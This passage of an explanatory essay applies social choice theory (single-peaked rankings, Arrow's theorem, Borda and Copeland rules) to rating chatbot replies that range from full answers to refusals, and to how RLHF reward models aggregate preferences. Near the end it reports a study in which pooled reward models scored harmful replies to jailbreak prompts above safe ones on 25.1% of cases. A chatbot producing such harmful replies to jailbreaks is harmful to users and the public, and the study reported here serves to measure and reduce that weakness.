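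Since p + q + k = n, the condition is equivalent to p being more than half of n, so on every pair the single-peaked raters on the winning side must by themselves form a majority of the whole panel. With 101 raters of whom ten deviate, at least 51 of the other 91 must agree on each pair. If those 91 split 51 to 40, the ten deviating raters cannot reverse the result, but if they split 50 to 41, the ten could.

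For rules with a lean, we count the fixed voters together with the single-peaked raters. Suppose the more helpful of two replies needs 67 of the 101 votes. The ten deviating raters cannot change the outcome if at least 67 of the other 91 prefer the more helpful reply, or if at most 56 do. If between 57 and 66 prefer it, the ten may decide the outcome.

The margin can be far stricter than necessary because it is based on the worst case for how deviating raters vote. A less demanding test uses the fact that two people with opposite rankings cancel out in every majority vote. For options a, b and c in that order on the axis, the two rankings that put b last are a-c-b and c-a-b, and their opposites are b-c-a and b-a-c. If each ranking that puts b last has no more supporters than its opposite, we can cancel all the deviating raters against single-peaked ones. An odd number of single-peaked rankings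 remains, so majority rule cannot produce a cycle on these three options. If every triple passes this test, the whole majority ranking is transitive. In the panel of 101, nobody held 2-1-3, the opposite of C's ranking. If one of the 50 raters with 2-3-1 had held it instead, there would have been no cycle.

### Testing whether some axis fits

Rankings that look wrong on one axis may fit another. Suppose three raters all dislike the partial answer most, perhaps because users can't tell what is missing:

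| Rater | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A | 1-2-4-5-3 |
| B | 2-4-1-5-3 |
| C | 4-5-2-1-3 |

Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, in *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity*, build an axis from the ends inwards. An option that any rater ranks last must stand at one end, since it would otherwise lie between two options that the rater prefers. If three or more options each come last for some rater, no axis fits. Otherwise, they place the one or two last-ranked options, remove them from all the rankings and repeat.

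Here everyone ranks reply 3 last, so it goes at one end, say the left. Among the remaining replies, A and B rank 5 last and C ranks 1 last. Since everyone ranks 3 below both, it doesn't restrict where they go, and we can put 1 next to 3 and 5 at the right end, with 2 and 4 in between. If 4 stood next to 1, it would lie between 1 and 2, but A ranks 4 below both. So 4 goes next to 5, and the axis is 3-1-2-4-5, which fits all three rankings.

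The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of raters times the number of options, which is about as long as it takes to read the rankings. When no axis fits, one of two patterns is to blame. Either there are three options each of which somebody ranks last of the three, or there are two raters and four options a, b, c and d such that:

- one rater puts a and d above b, and b above c
- the other puts c and d above b, and b above a

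The second pattern is the one that the clarifying question created in the first section.

A successful test on a few raters is weak evidence that they think in terms of the axis. A single ranking of five replies fits 16 of the 120 possible orders of those replies along an axis. Escoffier and colleagues show that four different rankings can still fit as many as eight orders. With nine or more different rankings, at most two orders can fit, one the reverse of the other.

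### Measuring the distance from single-peakedness

When no axis fits, we can ask how much would have to change before one did. Consider five raters on the original reply scale:

| Rater | Ranking | Single-peaked? | Swaps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1-2-3-4-5 | yes | 0 |
| B | 2-3-1-4-5 | yes | 0 |
| C | 4-3-5-2-1 | yes | 0 |
| D | 5-4-2-1-3 | no | 2 |
| E | 2-1-4-3-5 | no | 1 |

Replies 1, 3 and 5 each come last for some rater, so no axis fits all five rankings. On the original axis, we can make the profile single-peaked by deleting raters D and E, by deleting reply 3, or by swapping neighbouring replies within rankings. The last method takes three swaps in total, with at most two for any one rater.

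To find the number of swaps for D, we build the nearest single-peaked ranking from the bottom up. Its last reply must be 1 or 5. We choose 1 because it only has to move below reply 3, whereas 5 would have to move below four other replies. Next, reply 2 also has to move below reply 3. The rest is already in order, so two swaps turn D's ranking into 5-4-3-2-1. In general, the first step that takes the fewest swaps might not lead to the fewest swaps overall, so an algorithm records the fewest swaps needed for every unbroken stretch of the axis.

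The measures differ in how much computation they need. Here m is the number of options and n the number of raters:

| Measure | With a known axis | If any axis is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest raters to delete | Count the raters who don't fit | NP-complete |
| Fewest options to delete | Time proportional to m³n | Time proportional to m³n |
| Fewest swaps, in total or per rater | Time proportional to m²n | NP-complete |

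No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly on every large input. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) finds that several other measures are also mostly hard to compute when the axis is unknown and easy when it is known. The time for swaps in the table comes from a method by Faliszewski and colleagues, which is faster than the m³ steps per ranking in Elkind and colleagues' survey. The survey also reports a fast approximation for deleting raters, which removes at most twice as many as necessary.

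NP-completeness is not an obstacle for the reply scale, because five replies have only 60 possible axes, counting an axis and its reverse as one, and a computer can try them all. It becomes an obstacle when raters rank dozens of options and nobody has proposed an order for them.

We can't predict cycles from these numbers. In the table, two of the five raters deviate, yet majority rule produces no cycle and ranks the replies 2-1-4-3-5. In the panel of 101, a single deviating rater was enough for a cycle. The choice of measure also matters because deleting reply 3 from the table makes every rater fit, while deleting the deviating raters discards 40% of the five.

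### What the remedies give up

Arrow's theorem applies to any rule that must accept every ranking, so a remedy has to either drop one of his other conditions or limit which rankings the rule must accept.

| Remedy | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Use another axis that everyone's ranking fits | Nothing, if the axis is fixed in advance |
| Remove an option before anyone votes | Any collective judgement about that option |
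| Ignore the raters who deviate | IIA |
| Replace each ranking with the nearest single-peaked one | IIA and weak Pareto |
| Tie all options in the smallest set that beats everything outside it | IIA and weak Pareto |
| Use a two-step rule for single-peaked and single-dipped raters | A collective ranking, and anonymity between the two types |

Finding a better axis explains why there is no cycle, but it doesn't change the result under majority rule, which doesn't use the axis. Rules that lean toward one end of the axis do use it. If a developer fits an axis to each new set of rankings and then sets quotas along it, a rater who moves reply 3 in their ranking can change the quota for replies 1 and 2, which violates IIA.

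Elkind and colleagues report that a fast test can also determine whether raters can be split into two groups, each with its own axis. For three or more groups, the problem is NP-complete. Cycles can still occur with two axes, as in the opening example, where A and B share one axis and C fits another.

Deleting reply 3 from the table of five raters makes all the rankings single-peaked, but it also removes a possible compromise. In the opening cycle, a developer who sees the rankings before choosing which reply to remove can choose the winner, because removing reply 3 makes reply 1 win, removing reply 1 makes reply 2 win, and removing reply 2 makes reply 3 win.

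**Ignoring or correcting raters.** Suppose one rater holds 1-2-3, two hold 2-1-3 and two hold 3-1-2. If the developer ignores the two who hold 3-1-2, reply 2 beats reply 1 by two to one. If those two instead move reply 3 to the bottom, their rankings become single-peaked and count again, so reply 1 wins by three to two, even though nobody has changed how they rank replies 1 and 2. Replacing a ranking with the nearest single-peaked one can be worse than ignoring it. If every rater holds E's ranking, 2-1-4-3-5, the nearest single-peaked ranking is 2-1-3-4-5, which puts reply 3 above reply 4 although every rater prefers reply 4.

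The group can choose **the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside the set**. When majority rule has a single winner, this set contains only that option. In a cycle, it contains several, and the group can declare them tied or draw one at random. In the opening cycle, replies 1, 2 and 3 are tied. If C switches to 1-2-3, reply 1 rises above reply 2 even though no rater's preference between the two has changed, so the rule violates IIA.

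The set can also include an option that everyone considers worse than another. Suppose three raters rank the first four replies 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1 and 4-1-2-3. Only the last ranking is not single-peaked. Reply 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, so the smallest set contains all four. A random draw could then select reply 3, even though all three raters prefer reply 2. The developer could prevent this by first excluding every reply that all raters rank below some other reply, but that would not restore IIA.

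Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2024), in *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*, study groups with both types of preference. For example, dog owners may want a dog park nearby while some of their neighbours want it far away. They assume that everyone knows who has which type of preference, but not where each person's peak or dip lies. They find that every strategy-proof rule has two steps. First, people with single-peaked preferences report their favourites, which narrows the choice to one option or to two that are adjacent among the possible outcomes. If two remain, the rule chooses between them using everyone's preferences.

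*Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Gallo, 2024) describes the rules that treat people of the same type alike. Each rule first takes a median of the reported favourites and some fixed values, which may be single options or pairs of neighbouring options. It then sets a separate quota for each type, and the left option of a pair wins only if it meets both quotas.

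Suppose three single-peaked raters have the favourites 2, 2 and 5, and the fixed values are 1, the pair 3 and 4 (counted twice), and 5. In order, the seven values are 1, 2, 2, the pair, the pair, 5 and 5, so the median is the pair. Suppose also that reply 3, the partial answer, needs the support of two single-peaked raters and one single-dipped rater to beat reply 4, the explained refusal. Both raters whose favourite is 2 prefer reply 3 to reply 4, and so does a single-dipped rater whose least favourite is reply 5, so the panel chooses reply 3. Without the single-dipped rater's support, it would choose reply 4.

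These rules choose only one reply. Knowing the types would not help majority rule produce a ranking, since the opening cycle arises with two single-peaked raters and one single-dipped rater. The rules also require knowing each rater's type in advance. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues point out that if anyone may have either type of preference, strategy-proof rules with three or more possible outcomes are again dictatorial. A developer who learns a rater's type only from the ranking the rater submits cannot rely on these rules to prevent misreporting.

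## How often real rankings are single-peaked

Whether a panel needs any of these remedies depends on how well its raters' rankings fit a common axis. A transitive majority ranking is weak evidence of a good fit. Suppose three voters each pick a strict ranking of three options at random, which gives 216 equally likely profiles. In 48 of them, each option comes last for one voter, so no axis fits, but only 12 of those 48 produce a Condorcet cycle. The random rankings therefore fit a common axis 78% of the time and produce a transitive majority ranking 94% of the time.

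### Metrics as voters

*Beyond Arrow* measures both frequencies in data from HELM, a framework for evaluating language models. The data cover the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The options are models, and the voters are metrics, each of which ranks the models. Four of the six metrics measure accuracy and differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow in an answer. The other two measure the time a model takes and the length of its output, where less is better.

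Two subjects show what can happen with three metrics and three models:

| Subject | Accuracy | Time | Length | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human aging | GPT-4 (November), GPT-4 (June), GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (June), GPT-4 (November) | GPT-4 (June), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (November) | GPT-4 (June), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (November) |
| Formal logic | GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 | Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 | Cycle |

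In human aging, each metric puts a different model first, but the June version of GPT-4 is never last, so an axis with that version in the middle fits all three rankings. In formal logic, each model comes last in one ranking, and combining the rankings produces a cycle.

The study covers 83 sets of three to nine models, 60 of them chosen at random, and all 42 sets of three or more metrics. Pairing each set of models with each set of metrics gives 3,486 settings, each with 57 profiles, one per subject. In 40.9% of the settings, the rankings are single-peaked on all 57 subjects. That share is 99.0% for settings with only accuracy metrics and 33.1% for settings that include time or length.

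The 99.0% is weak evidence about single-peakedness in general, because the accuracy metrics are nearly identical and rankings that agree always fit an axis. The test also allows a different axis for each subject, which is enough for majority rule, but quotas along an axis need the same axis for every subject.

With exactly three metrics, the shares of individual profiles are as follows:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Transitive majority |
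|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for time or length | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, plus time and length | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The last row comes closest to a real trade-off, because the three metrics measure different things. Most of these profiles fit no axis, but four in five still have a transitive majority. However, a search through many combinations of models and metrics, including three additional metrics, found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

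Single-peakedness also becomes rarer as the number of options grows. With three metrics, 92.6% of profiles are single-peaked for three models, 58.8% for five and 33.3% for seven. Random rankings would give 77.8%, 11.0% and 0.4%. The real rankings are therefore far more structured than random ones, even with seven models, where most profiles are not single-peaked.

The 40.9% figure depends partly on breaking ties alphabetically, and ties are common because metrics often give several models the same score. Reverse alphabetical order gives 38.5%, and only 34.7% of settings pass under both alphabetical rules. Random tie-breaking gives 30.3% on average. The share of single-peaked profiles hardly changes, at 69.1% with alphabetical and 70.0% with random tie-breaking. The figure for whole settings varies more because a single failure among 57 subjects disqualifies a setting.

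Two other collections of data give much weaker results. Both compare machine-learning methods for classification:

| Collection | Methods | Metrics | Datasets | Single-peaked | Transitive majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMLB | 6 | Accuracy and two kinds of robustness | 63 | 7 | 51 |
| OpenML | 7 | Accuracy, training time and test time | 80 | 0 | 40 |

Random rankings would be single-peaked on one or two of the PMLB datasets and probably on none of the OpenML ones. The OpenML metrics therefore show no sign of a common axis. The majority preference is still transitive on half of the datasets, and one method beats all the others on 61 of the 80.

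A user who cares about both accuracy and speed weighs them against each other to rank the models, whereas each metric ranks the models by one quality alone. The benchmark results therefore show how often different qualities of the same options line up on an axis, not how often people's preferences do. Three voters are also a very small electorate. In a panel of a hundred, one unusual ranking is enough to rule out an axis that suits the other 99.

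### Elections and Deliberative Polls

Condorcet cycles seem to be rare in real elections. Elkind and colleagues cite five publications from 1970 to 1998 that suggest this. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) cites later work with the same conclusion, but adds that not all researchers accept it. Even if cycles are rare, voters' rankings need not be single-peaked, as the benchmark data show.

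In a large electorate, a single axis will almost never fit everyone's ranking. List and colleagues therefore measure *proximity to single-peakedness*, the share of people who fit the axis that suits the most people. With five options, this share is at least 13%. Each strict ranking fits 13% of the possible axes, so the average axis fits 13% of the people, and the best axis fits at least as many. The minimum is 33% with four options and 67% with three.

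List and colleagues used this measure to test an old idea, that discussion brings people's preferences closer to single-peakedness. Their data come from nine Deliberative Polls. In such a poll, the organisers interview a random sample of the public, send out balanced briefing material and invite the participants to a weekend of discussion. The participants talk in small groups, question experts and policymakers, and then answer the original questions again. The nine polls asked for rankings on 13 issues:

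| Issues | Number of issues | Options | Average share on the best axis before | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little public attention (electricity policies in Texas, tax sharing around New Haven) | 7 | 4 | 48.6% | +14.1 |
| Some attention (goals for electricity policy in Texas) | 3 | 4 or 5 | 30.8% | +11.6 |
| Much attention (an Australian republic, the British monarchy, New Haven airport) | 3 | 3 | 75.1% | −0.6 |

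Over all 13 issues, the average share rises from about 51% to 61%. The well-known issues start highest, mainly because they have only three options, for which the minimum share is 67%. Their starting share of 75.1% is about a quarter of the way from that minimum to full single-peakedness. The little-known issues start at 48.6%, a similar 23% of the way from their own minimum. Ties lower these figures somewhat, because many participants were indifferent between some options.

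So before discussion, the rankings had only modest structure, and even afterwards about four people in ten did not fit the best axis. The safety margin from the previous section would rarely help such a group. If 39% deviate, the other 61% must agree on each pair of options by more than four to one to form a majority of the whole group on their own. Majority rule can still work without this guarantee if the deviating rankings largely cancel each other out. In simulations by List and colleagues with 101 voters and three options, the closer the rankings were to single-peaked, the more likely there was to be an option that no other could beat.

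The axis that fitted the most people changed during the weekend on eight of the 13 issues. If a designer had set quotas along the old axis, they would have matched the participants' new rankings less well than quotas along the new one. List and colleagues estimate that the increase in single-peakedness would pass a conventional significance test on nine issues, but they offer this only as a rough guide, because the axis is chosen from the data and can change over the weekend.

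#### Why discussion might help

Agreement would make rankings single-peaked automatically, but discussion did not generally increase it. List and colleagues measured agreement by summing the squared shares of people who put each option first. This sum is 1 if everyone has the same favourite and lower if favourites are spread out. It fell by 0.046 on average and rose on only four of the 13 issues.

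They suggest instead that people came to agree on what the choice was about. In the electricity polls, for example, participants might learn that wind power pollutes least but costs most, that coal pollutes most but costs least, and that natural gas lies in between. They could then all order these sources from cheapest to cleanest while disagreeing about how much to pay for cleaner air. The share rose most on tax sharing around New Haven, where the options already had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing, but it also rose clearly on most of the issues without such an order.

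Another possible explanation is that participants copied their rankings from politicians they liked. To test this, for ten issues, List and colleagues split the participants into halves by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. The share whose rankings were single-peaked on the best axis rose by 14.7 percentage points in the better-informed half and by 5.2 in the other. On the well-known issues, it rose by 8.1 points among the better informed and fell by 10.6 among the rest. These results fit the idea that learning matters, but they don't rule out copying, because people who know more facts may also know better what politicians think.

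In an experiment within the New Haven poll, half of the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first. According to List and colleagues, the results suggest that most of the increase came from the discussions and not from anything people did between the first interview and the weekend. Raters who compare chatbot replies usually work alone, so they may not converge on an axis in the same way.

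### Votes on chatbot replies

Chatbot Arena is a website where users see replies from two language models and vote for the better one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested whether such votes are consistent with giving each model a single score. From 57,477 comparisons, Xing removed ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group of these pairs had 15,001 votes on 32 models and covered 74 of the 496 possible pairs.

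In the usual scoring model, the odds multiply. If A beats B by three to two and B beats C by three to two, A should beat C by nine to four, with about 69% of the votes. Xing works with the logarithms of the odds, which should add up to zero around any cycle of models. The *cyclic component*, the part of the data that no set of scores can reproduce, accounted for 4.2% of the total variation in the log odds, weighted by the number of votes. Chance alone would have produced 2.5% on average, and 4.2% or more with a probability of 0.008.

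The name is misleading, because a cyclic component doesn't require a Condorcet cycle. If A beats C by only 60% in the example, the odds fail to multiply, but the majority ranking is still A-B-C. Nor does it require anyone to deviate from an axis. Suppose 100 raters hold these rankings:

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1-2-3 |
| 20 | 2-1-3 |
| 40 | 3-2-1 |

All the rankings are single-peaked, and the majority ranking is 2-1-3. Reply 2 beats both reply 1 and reply 3 by 60 to 40, so in a scoring model replies 1 and 3 would have the same score and split the votes evenly, but 60 raters prefer reply 1 to reply 3. Xing's result is therefore evidence against a single score for each model, but not against transitive majorities or single-peaked rankings.

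The effect is also small. Xing estimates that the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote after allowing for noise, and a yes-or-no vote can carry at most one bit. The result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100, but it weakened to a probability of 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a vote for each side.

#### Other sources of cycles

Real pooled votes can also contain Condorcet cycles when every individual ranking fits the axis. The simplest cause is noise. If three replies are equally good and separate groups of raters vote on each pair, each of the three majorities is like a coin toss. Two of the eight possible combinations are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Xing's test allows for noise by comparing the real votes with 2,000 sets of random votes generated from the best-fitting scores.

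Xing's own explanation is differences in attention. Suppose reply A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C. If A is better than C mostly because C contains a subtle error that few users notice, A may beat C by less than it beats B. The odds of A beating C are then not the product of the odds of A beating B and B beating C. In Xing's model, inattention alone can't produce a Condorcet cycle because it never reverses a majority, but it can produce one when combined with habits such as choosing whichever reply is longer or comes first.

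Xing also examined an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the same difference varied by a factor of six, even though each question had a correct answer. The experiment doesn't show why, and judging angles is much simpler than judging replies. In the Arena votes, the excess cyclic component was largest for coding questions, where mistakes can be hard to spot, but there were too few votes to be confident in this result.

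Pooling votes on different prompts can produce a cycle even if all users agree. Suppose everybody ranks three models A-B-C on coding, B-C-A on poetry and C-A-B on history. If each topic gets a third of the votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The topics play the role of voters, and no user has a cyclic or unusual preference about any single prompt. Xing names pooling over both prompts and people as another possible source of the Arena pattern.

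Even when every ranking is single-peaked, majority votes can form a cycle if different raters vote on different pairs. Suppose some raters rank three options 1-2-3 and others rank them 3-2-1. If the first group compares 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, while the second compares 1 with 3, then 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. There would have been no cycle if all the raters had voted on every pair.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measured a similar misfit in three sets of human judgements: ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi and votes on chatbot replies. They used software to turn each item's text into a list of numbers, grouped the items that these numbers did not distinguish, and fitted one score to each group. The remaining misfit, which they call the agreement cost, grew in all three datasets as the groups became finer.

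Part of the reason is that grouping hides cycles. If three replies form a cycle but the software treats two of them as the same, only two options remain and the cycle disappears. But the agreement cost is not a count of cycles, because, like Xing's cyclic component, it can be positive without any majority cycle. It also doesn't show how many people deviate from an axis. The joke and sushi data would suit that question better than Arena votes, because each person judged many items, but Dong and colleagues combined these judgements into the share of people who prefer one item to the other in each pair, which discards the individual rankings.

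### Full answers, partial answers and refusals

No one in these studies ranked a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal to the same request, so the studies don't test single-peakedness on anything like the reply scale or estimate how often raters would put the partial answer last.

Data on content moderation come closer in form because they use an ordered scale of harm. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied a dataset of 20,148 online posts in which three people labelled each post as normal, offensive or hateful. The labellers disagreed on about half of the posts. In a test sample, 42.6% of the disagreements were only about whether a post was offensive or hateful. In these cases, labellers who disagreed often highlighted the same words as their reason, which suggests they drew the line in different places. With three labels per post, however,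 Muhumuza and colleagues could not separate such differences from mistakes.

Labels also can't show whether rankings are single-peaked, because they record only a first choice. A poll that asked raters only for their favourite reply would have the same problem. A rater whose favourite is the partial answer can't rank it last, so their ranking is single-peaked. But a rater whose favourite is the full answer has a single-peaked ranking only if they put the partial answer ahead of the refusal.

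We can learn a little more from votes on pairs if the same people judge every pair. Suppose 60% prefer the full answer to the partial answer, and 55% prefer the refusal to the partial answer. These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of the raters must prefer both to the partial answer, which means they rank it last. If the two shares add up to 100% or less, there may be no raters who rank it last, but there could still be many. For example, if half the raters rank the partial answer first and half rank it last, each share is exactly 50%.

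A direct test would have each rater rank all the replies to the same request, with the axis fixed beforehand. If raters ranked three replies at random, a third of the rankings would put the middle reply last and so not fit the axis. With five replies, 87% would not fit. The actual shares would have to be well below these figures to show that raters see the replies as points on a line. Some raters should also rank the same replies again later, since a ranking that fails the test once and passes it the next time may have been a mistake. Varying the requests would also help, because a partial answer may be a sensible compromise for a question about household chemicals but useless for one about a medicine dose.

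## Helpfulness against caution: what preference training does with rankings

Even if every rater's ranking fits the reply scale, the winning reply depends on how the developer combines the rankings. The standard method for chatbots is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), not a vote. Developers turn raters' choices between pairs of replies into a score for every reply, then train the chatbot to give replies with high scores.

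### From pairwise choices to one score

A rater reads a request and two replies and picks the better reply. From many such choices, developers fit a *reward model*, a program that assigns a score r to any reply to any request. They usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that a rater picks x over y depends only on the difference between the two scores:

> probability of picking x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

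Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The software adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a total penalty, to which each choice adds minus the logarithm of the probability that the scores gave it.

Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one, where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

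Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this procedure treats disagreement between raters as noise around one shared opinion. If raters really want different things, fitting the scores amounts to aggregating their preferences, and we can ask which voting rule it follows.

### Why the order matches the Borda count

In the earlier Borda example, three of the five raters ranked the replies 1-2-3 and two ranked them 2-3-1. If many comparisons are split equally among the three pairs and a random rater judges each one, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for reply 1, 0.31 for reply 2 and −1.24 for reply 3.

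| Pair | Raters who prefer the former | Probability from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 60% | 42% |
| 1 over 3 | 60% | 78% |
| 2 over 3 | 100% | 82% |

The scores don't match any of the three shares, but they do match each reply's total. In the data, reply 1 wins 60% of the time against each of the other two replies, for a total of 120%. The scores predict 42% against one and 78% against the other, which also total 120%. The totals always match at the best fit because each comparison moves a reply's score up or down in proportion to the gap between its actual and fitted shares, and at the best fit these effects cancel out.

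A reply with a higher fitted score has a higher fitted probability of beating each opponent. If we count each reply as drawing with itself, all replies face the same opponents, so the reply with the higher score has the higher average share of wins. This average is the Borda count divided by a constant. The raters in the example give replies 1, 2 and 3 Borda scores of 6, 7 and 2, and the fitted scores rank them in the same order.

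Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments. The result holds under these conditions:

- There are enough comparisons for the recorded shares to equal those of the whole panel.
- The raters who judge a pair are a random sample of the panel.
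- Every pair of replies is equally likely to come up.
- Each reply can receive any score, whatever the scores of the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty for large scores, because a unanimous preference could otherwise push two scores apart without limit.

Halpern and colleagues relax the condition on pairs. If a sampling process draws some replies more often than others, the Borda count weights opponents by how often they appear. In the example, reply 2 does 40 percentage points better than reply 1 against reply 3, and 10 points worse against replies 1 and 2, counting a reply's comparison with itself as a draw. Reply 2 comes first only if reply 3 makes up more than a fifth of the sample. With the same rater preferences, reply 1 comes first if the sample contains three wordings of reply 1, three of reply 2 and one of reply 3.

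Leaving out a pair altogether can have the same effect. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows this for a Condorcet cycle. With the five raters above, reply 1 comes first if nobody compares replies 2 and 3, and reply 2 comes first if nobody compares replies 1 and 2.

### Single-peaked raters do not rescue the method

Both rankings in the example are single-peaked on the reply scale. Majority rule ranks the replies 1-2-3, since three of the five raters prefer reply 1 to each of the others. The fitted scores put reply 2 first, even though it would lose to reply 1 if the developer dropped reply 3, as shown earlier. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same profile, with colours in place of replies, to show that RLHF can overrule a majority and violate IIA.

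When preferences are single-peaked, some rules satisfy IIA together with Arrow's other conditions. The developer still has to choose one of those rules, and the Borda count is not among them.

Training can magnify the difference. Reply 2 leads reply 1 by only 0.31 points, but with β = 10, training multiplies the odds of giving reply 2 rather than reply 1 by about 21. A chatbot that gave the two replies equally often before training would then give reply 2 about 21 times as often as reply 1.

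If the same odd number of raters judge every pair, a simple fix is to replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers do this. The fitted order then ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. This is the *Copeland rule*. Single-peaked rankings produce no majority cycles, so this order is the majority ranking and satisfies IIA. In the example, it is 1-2-3.

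*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF can also respect majorities without this step. According to Dong and colleagues, this result assumes that a single rater labels each comparison. Every recorded share is then 0% or 100%, so the recorded majority on a pair is one person's choice and may differ from what most of the panel would choose.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness labels in one pool

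Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effects of pooling on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Half of its labels record which of two replies is more helpful and honest, and the other half which is more harmless. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then compared the scores of safe and harmful replies to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

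| Labels used | Harmful reply scores higher | Score agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling the labels kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but the harmful reply still scored higher on 25.1% of the jailbreaks. Siththaranjan and colleagues then estimated a range of scores for each reply and judged it by a value near the bottom of its range. The better of two versions reduced the rate to 13.4%, with an accuracy on helpfulness of 66.2%. The method does not require anyone's preferences to have a particular shape.

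Pooling labels for two separate qualities also differs from asking raters to weigh both qualities themselves. Suppose the helpfulness labels rank the five replies 1-2-3-4-5 and the harmlessness labels rank them 5-4-3-2-1. The pooled scores put the full answer first if more than half of the labels concern helpfulness, and the bare refusal first if fewer than half do. No mixture of the labels puts a compromise first, but raters who weigh both qualities may well favour one.

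### What the theorems would require of a rating exercise

A developer who wanted to rely on the theorems for single-peaked rankings would have to collect and combine judgements differently. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, discuss how differences between voting and RLHF affect the use of results from social choice theory. Three of them matter most here:

| The theorems require | Common practice |
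|---|---|
| One axis that fits every rater's ranking | Replies that also differ in length, style and accuracy |
| Rankings of the same replies by every rater | Few labels per pair, often from different raters |
| A majority or quota rule for each request | One score function for all requests |

**A shared axis.** If the answer with warnings is long and repetitive, a rater who would otherwise rank the replies 1-2-3 may rank them 1-3-2, which is not single-peaked. To avoid this, the developer could write five replies that differ in caution but are equally long, clear and accurate. In ordinary training, however, the chatbot produces the candidates. Halpern and colleagues note that these often include many rewordings of the same answer, which have no natural places on an axis.

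*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports that very few public datasets contain several labels for each item. One choice per rater isn't enough to show whether that rater ranks the partial answer last among replies 1, 3 and 5. The rater has to compare the partial answer with each of the other two.

A full ranking doesn't have to take much longer. A rater whose ranking of the five replies is single-peaked can give it in four comparisons instead of ten. The rater first compares replies 1 and 5 and ranks the worse one last, then compares the two ends of what remains, and repeats this until one reply is left. But this shortcut assumes that the ranking fits the axis, so the developer would first need to test that with more comparisons.

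The labels must also reflect what raters think. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports systematic inconsistencies in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, so whether a reply counts as harmful can depend on which raters the developer includes.

**A rule for each request.** The developer would apply majority rule, or a quota that favours caution, to each request's rankings separately. A panel might rank the answer with warnings first for a question about household chemicals and the bare refusal first for a request to help poison someone.

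A single score function can fail even on one request. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three options on a line. If the score is a fixed multiple of an option's position, only two rankings are possible, left to right and right to left. A score that only rises or only falls with caution could therefore never put reply 2 first, even if every rater did. To do so, the score would have to rise to a peak at reply 2 and then fall.

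But a chatbot must answer requests that no panel has voted on, and the theorems provide no way to extend a panel's verdicts to them. The developer would still have to train a model to predict those verdicts, and its predictions could violate weak Pareto or IIA even if the original votes satisfied both.

### The case for pooling

The Borda count uses information that majority rule ignores. In the example, reply 1 beats reply 2 by only three to two, and two raters rank reply 1 last, while nobody ranks reply 2 last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, which may suit someone who wants a chatbot to be acceptable to many different users.

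Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling also finds the reply with the highest average value to raters when raters' departures from the average are independent across replies and follow the same, reasonably regular distribution. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF comes close to the highest achievable average usefulness if the training samples follow the same distribution as the outputs of the model before RLHF. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

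On the reply scale, however, departures from the average are unlikely to be independent. Someone who values a full answer unusually highly probably also values an answer with warnings more than most people do, and a bare refusal less. Places in a ranking don't show how strong these preferences are, either. Each row below is consistent with the five rankings in the example:

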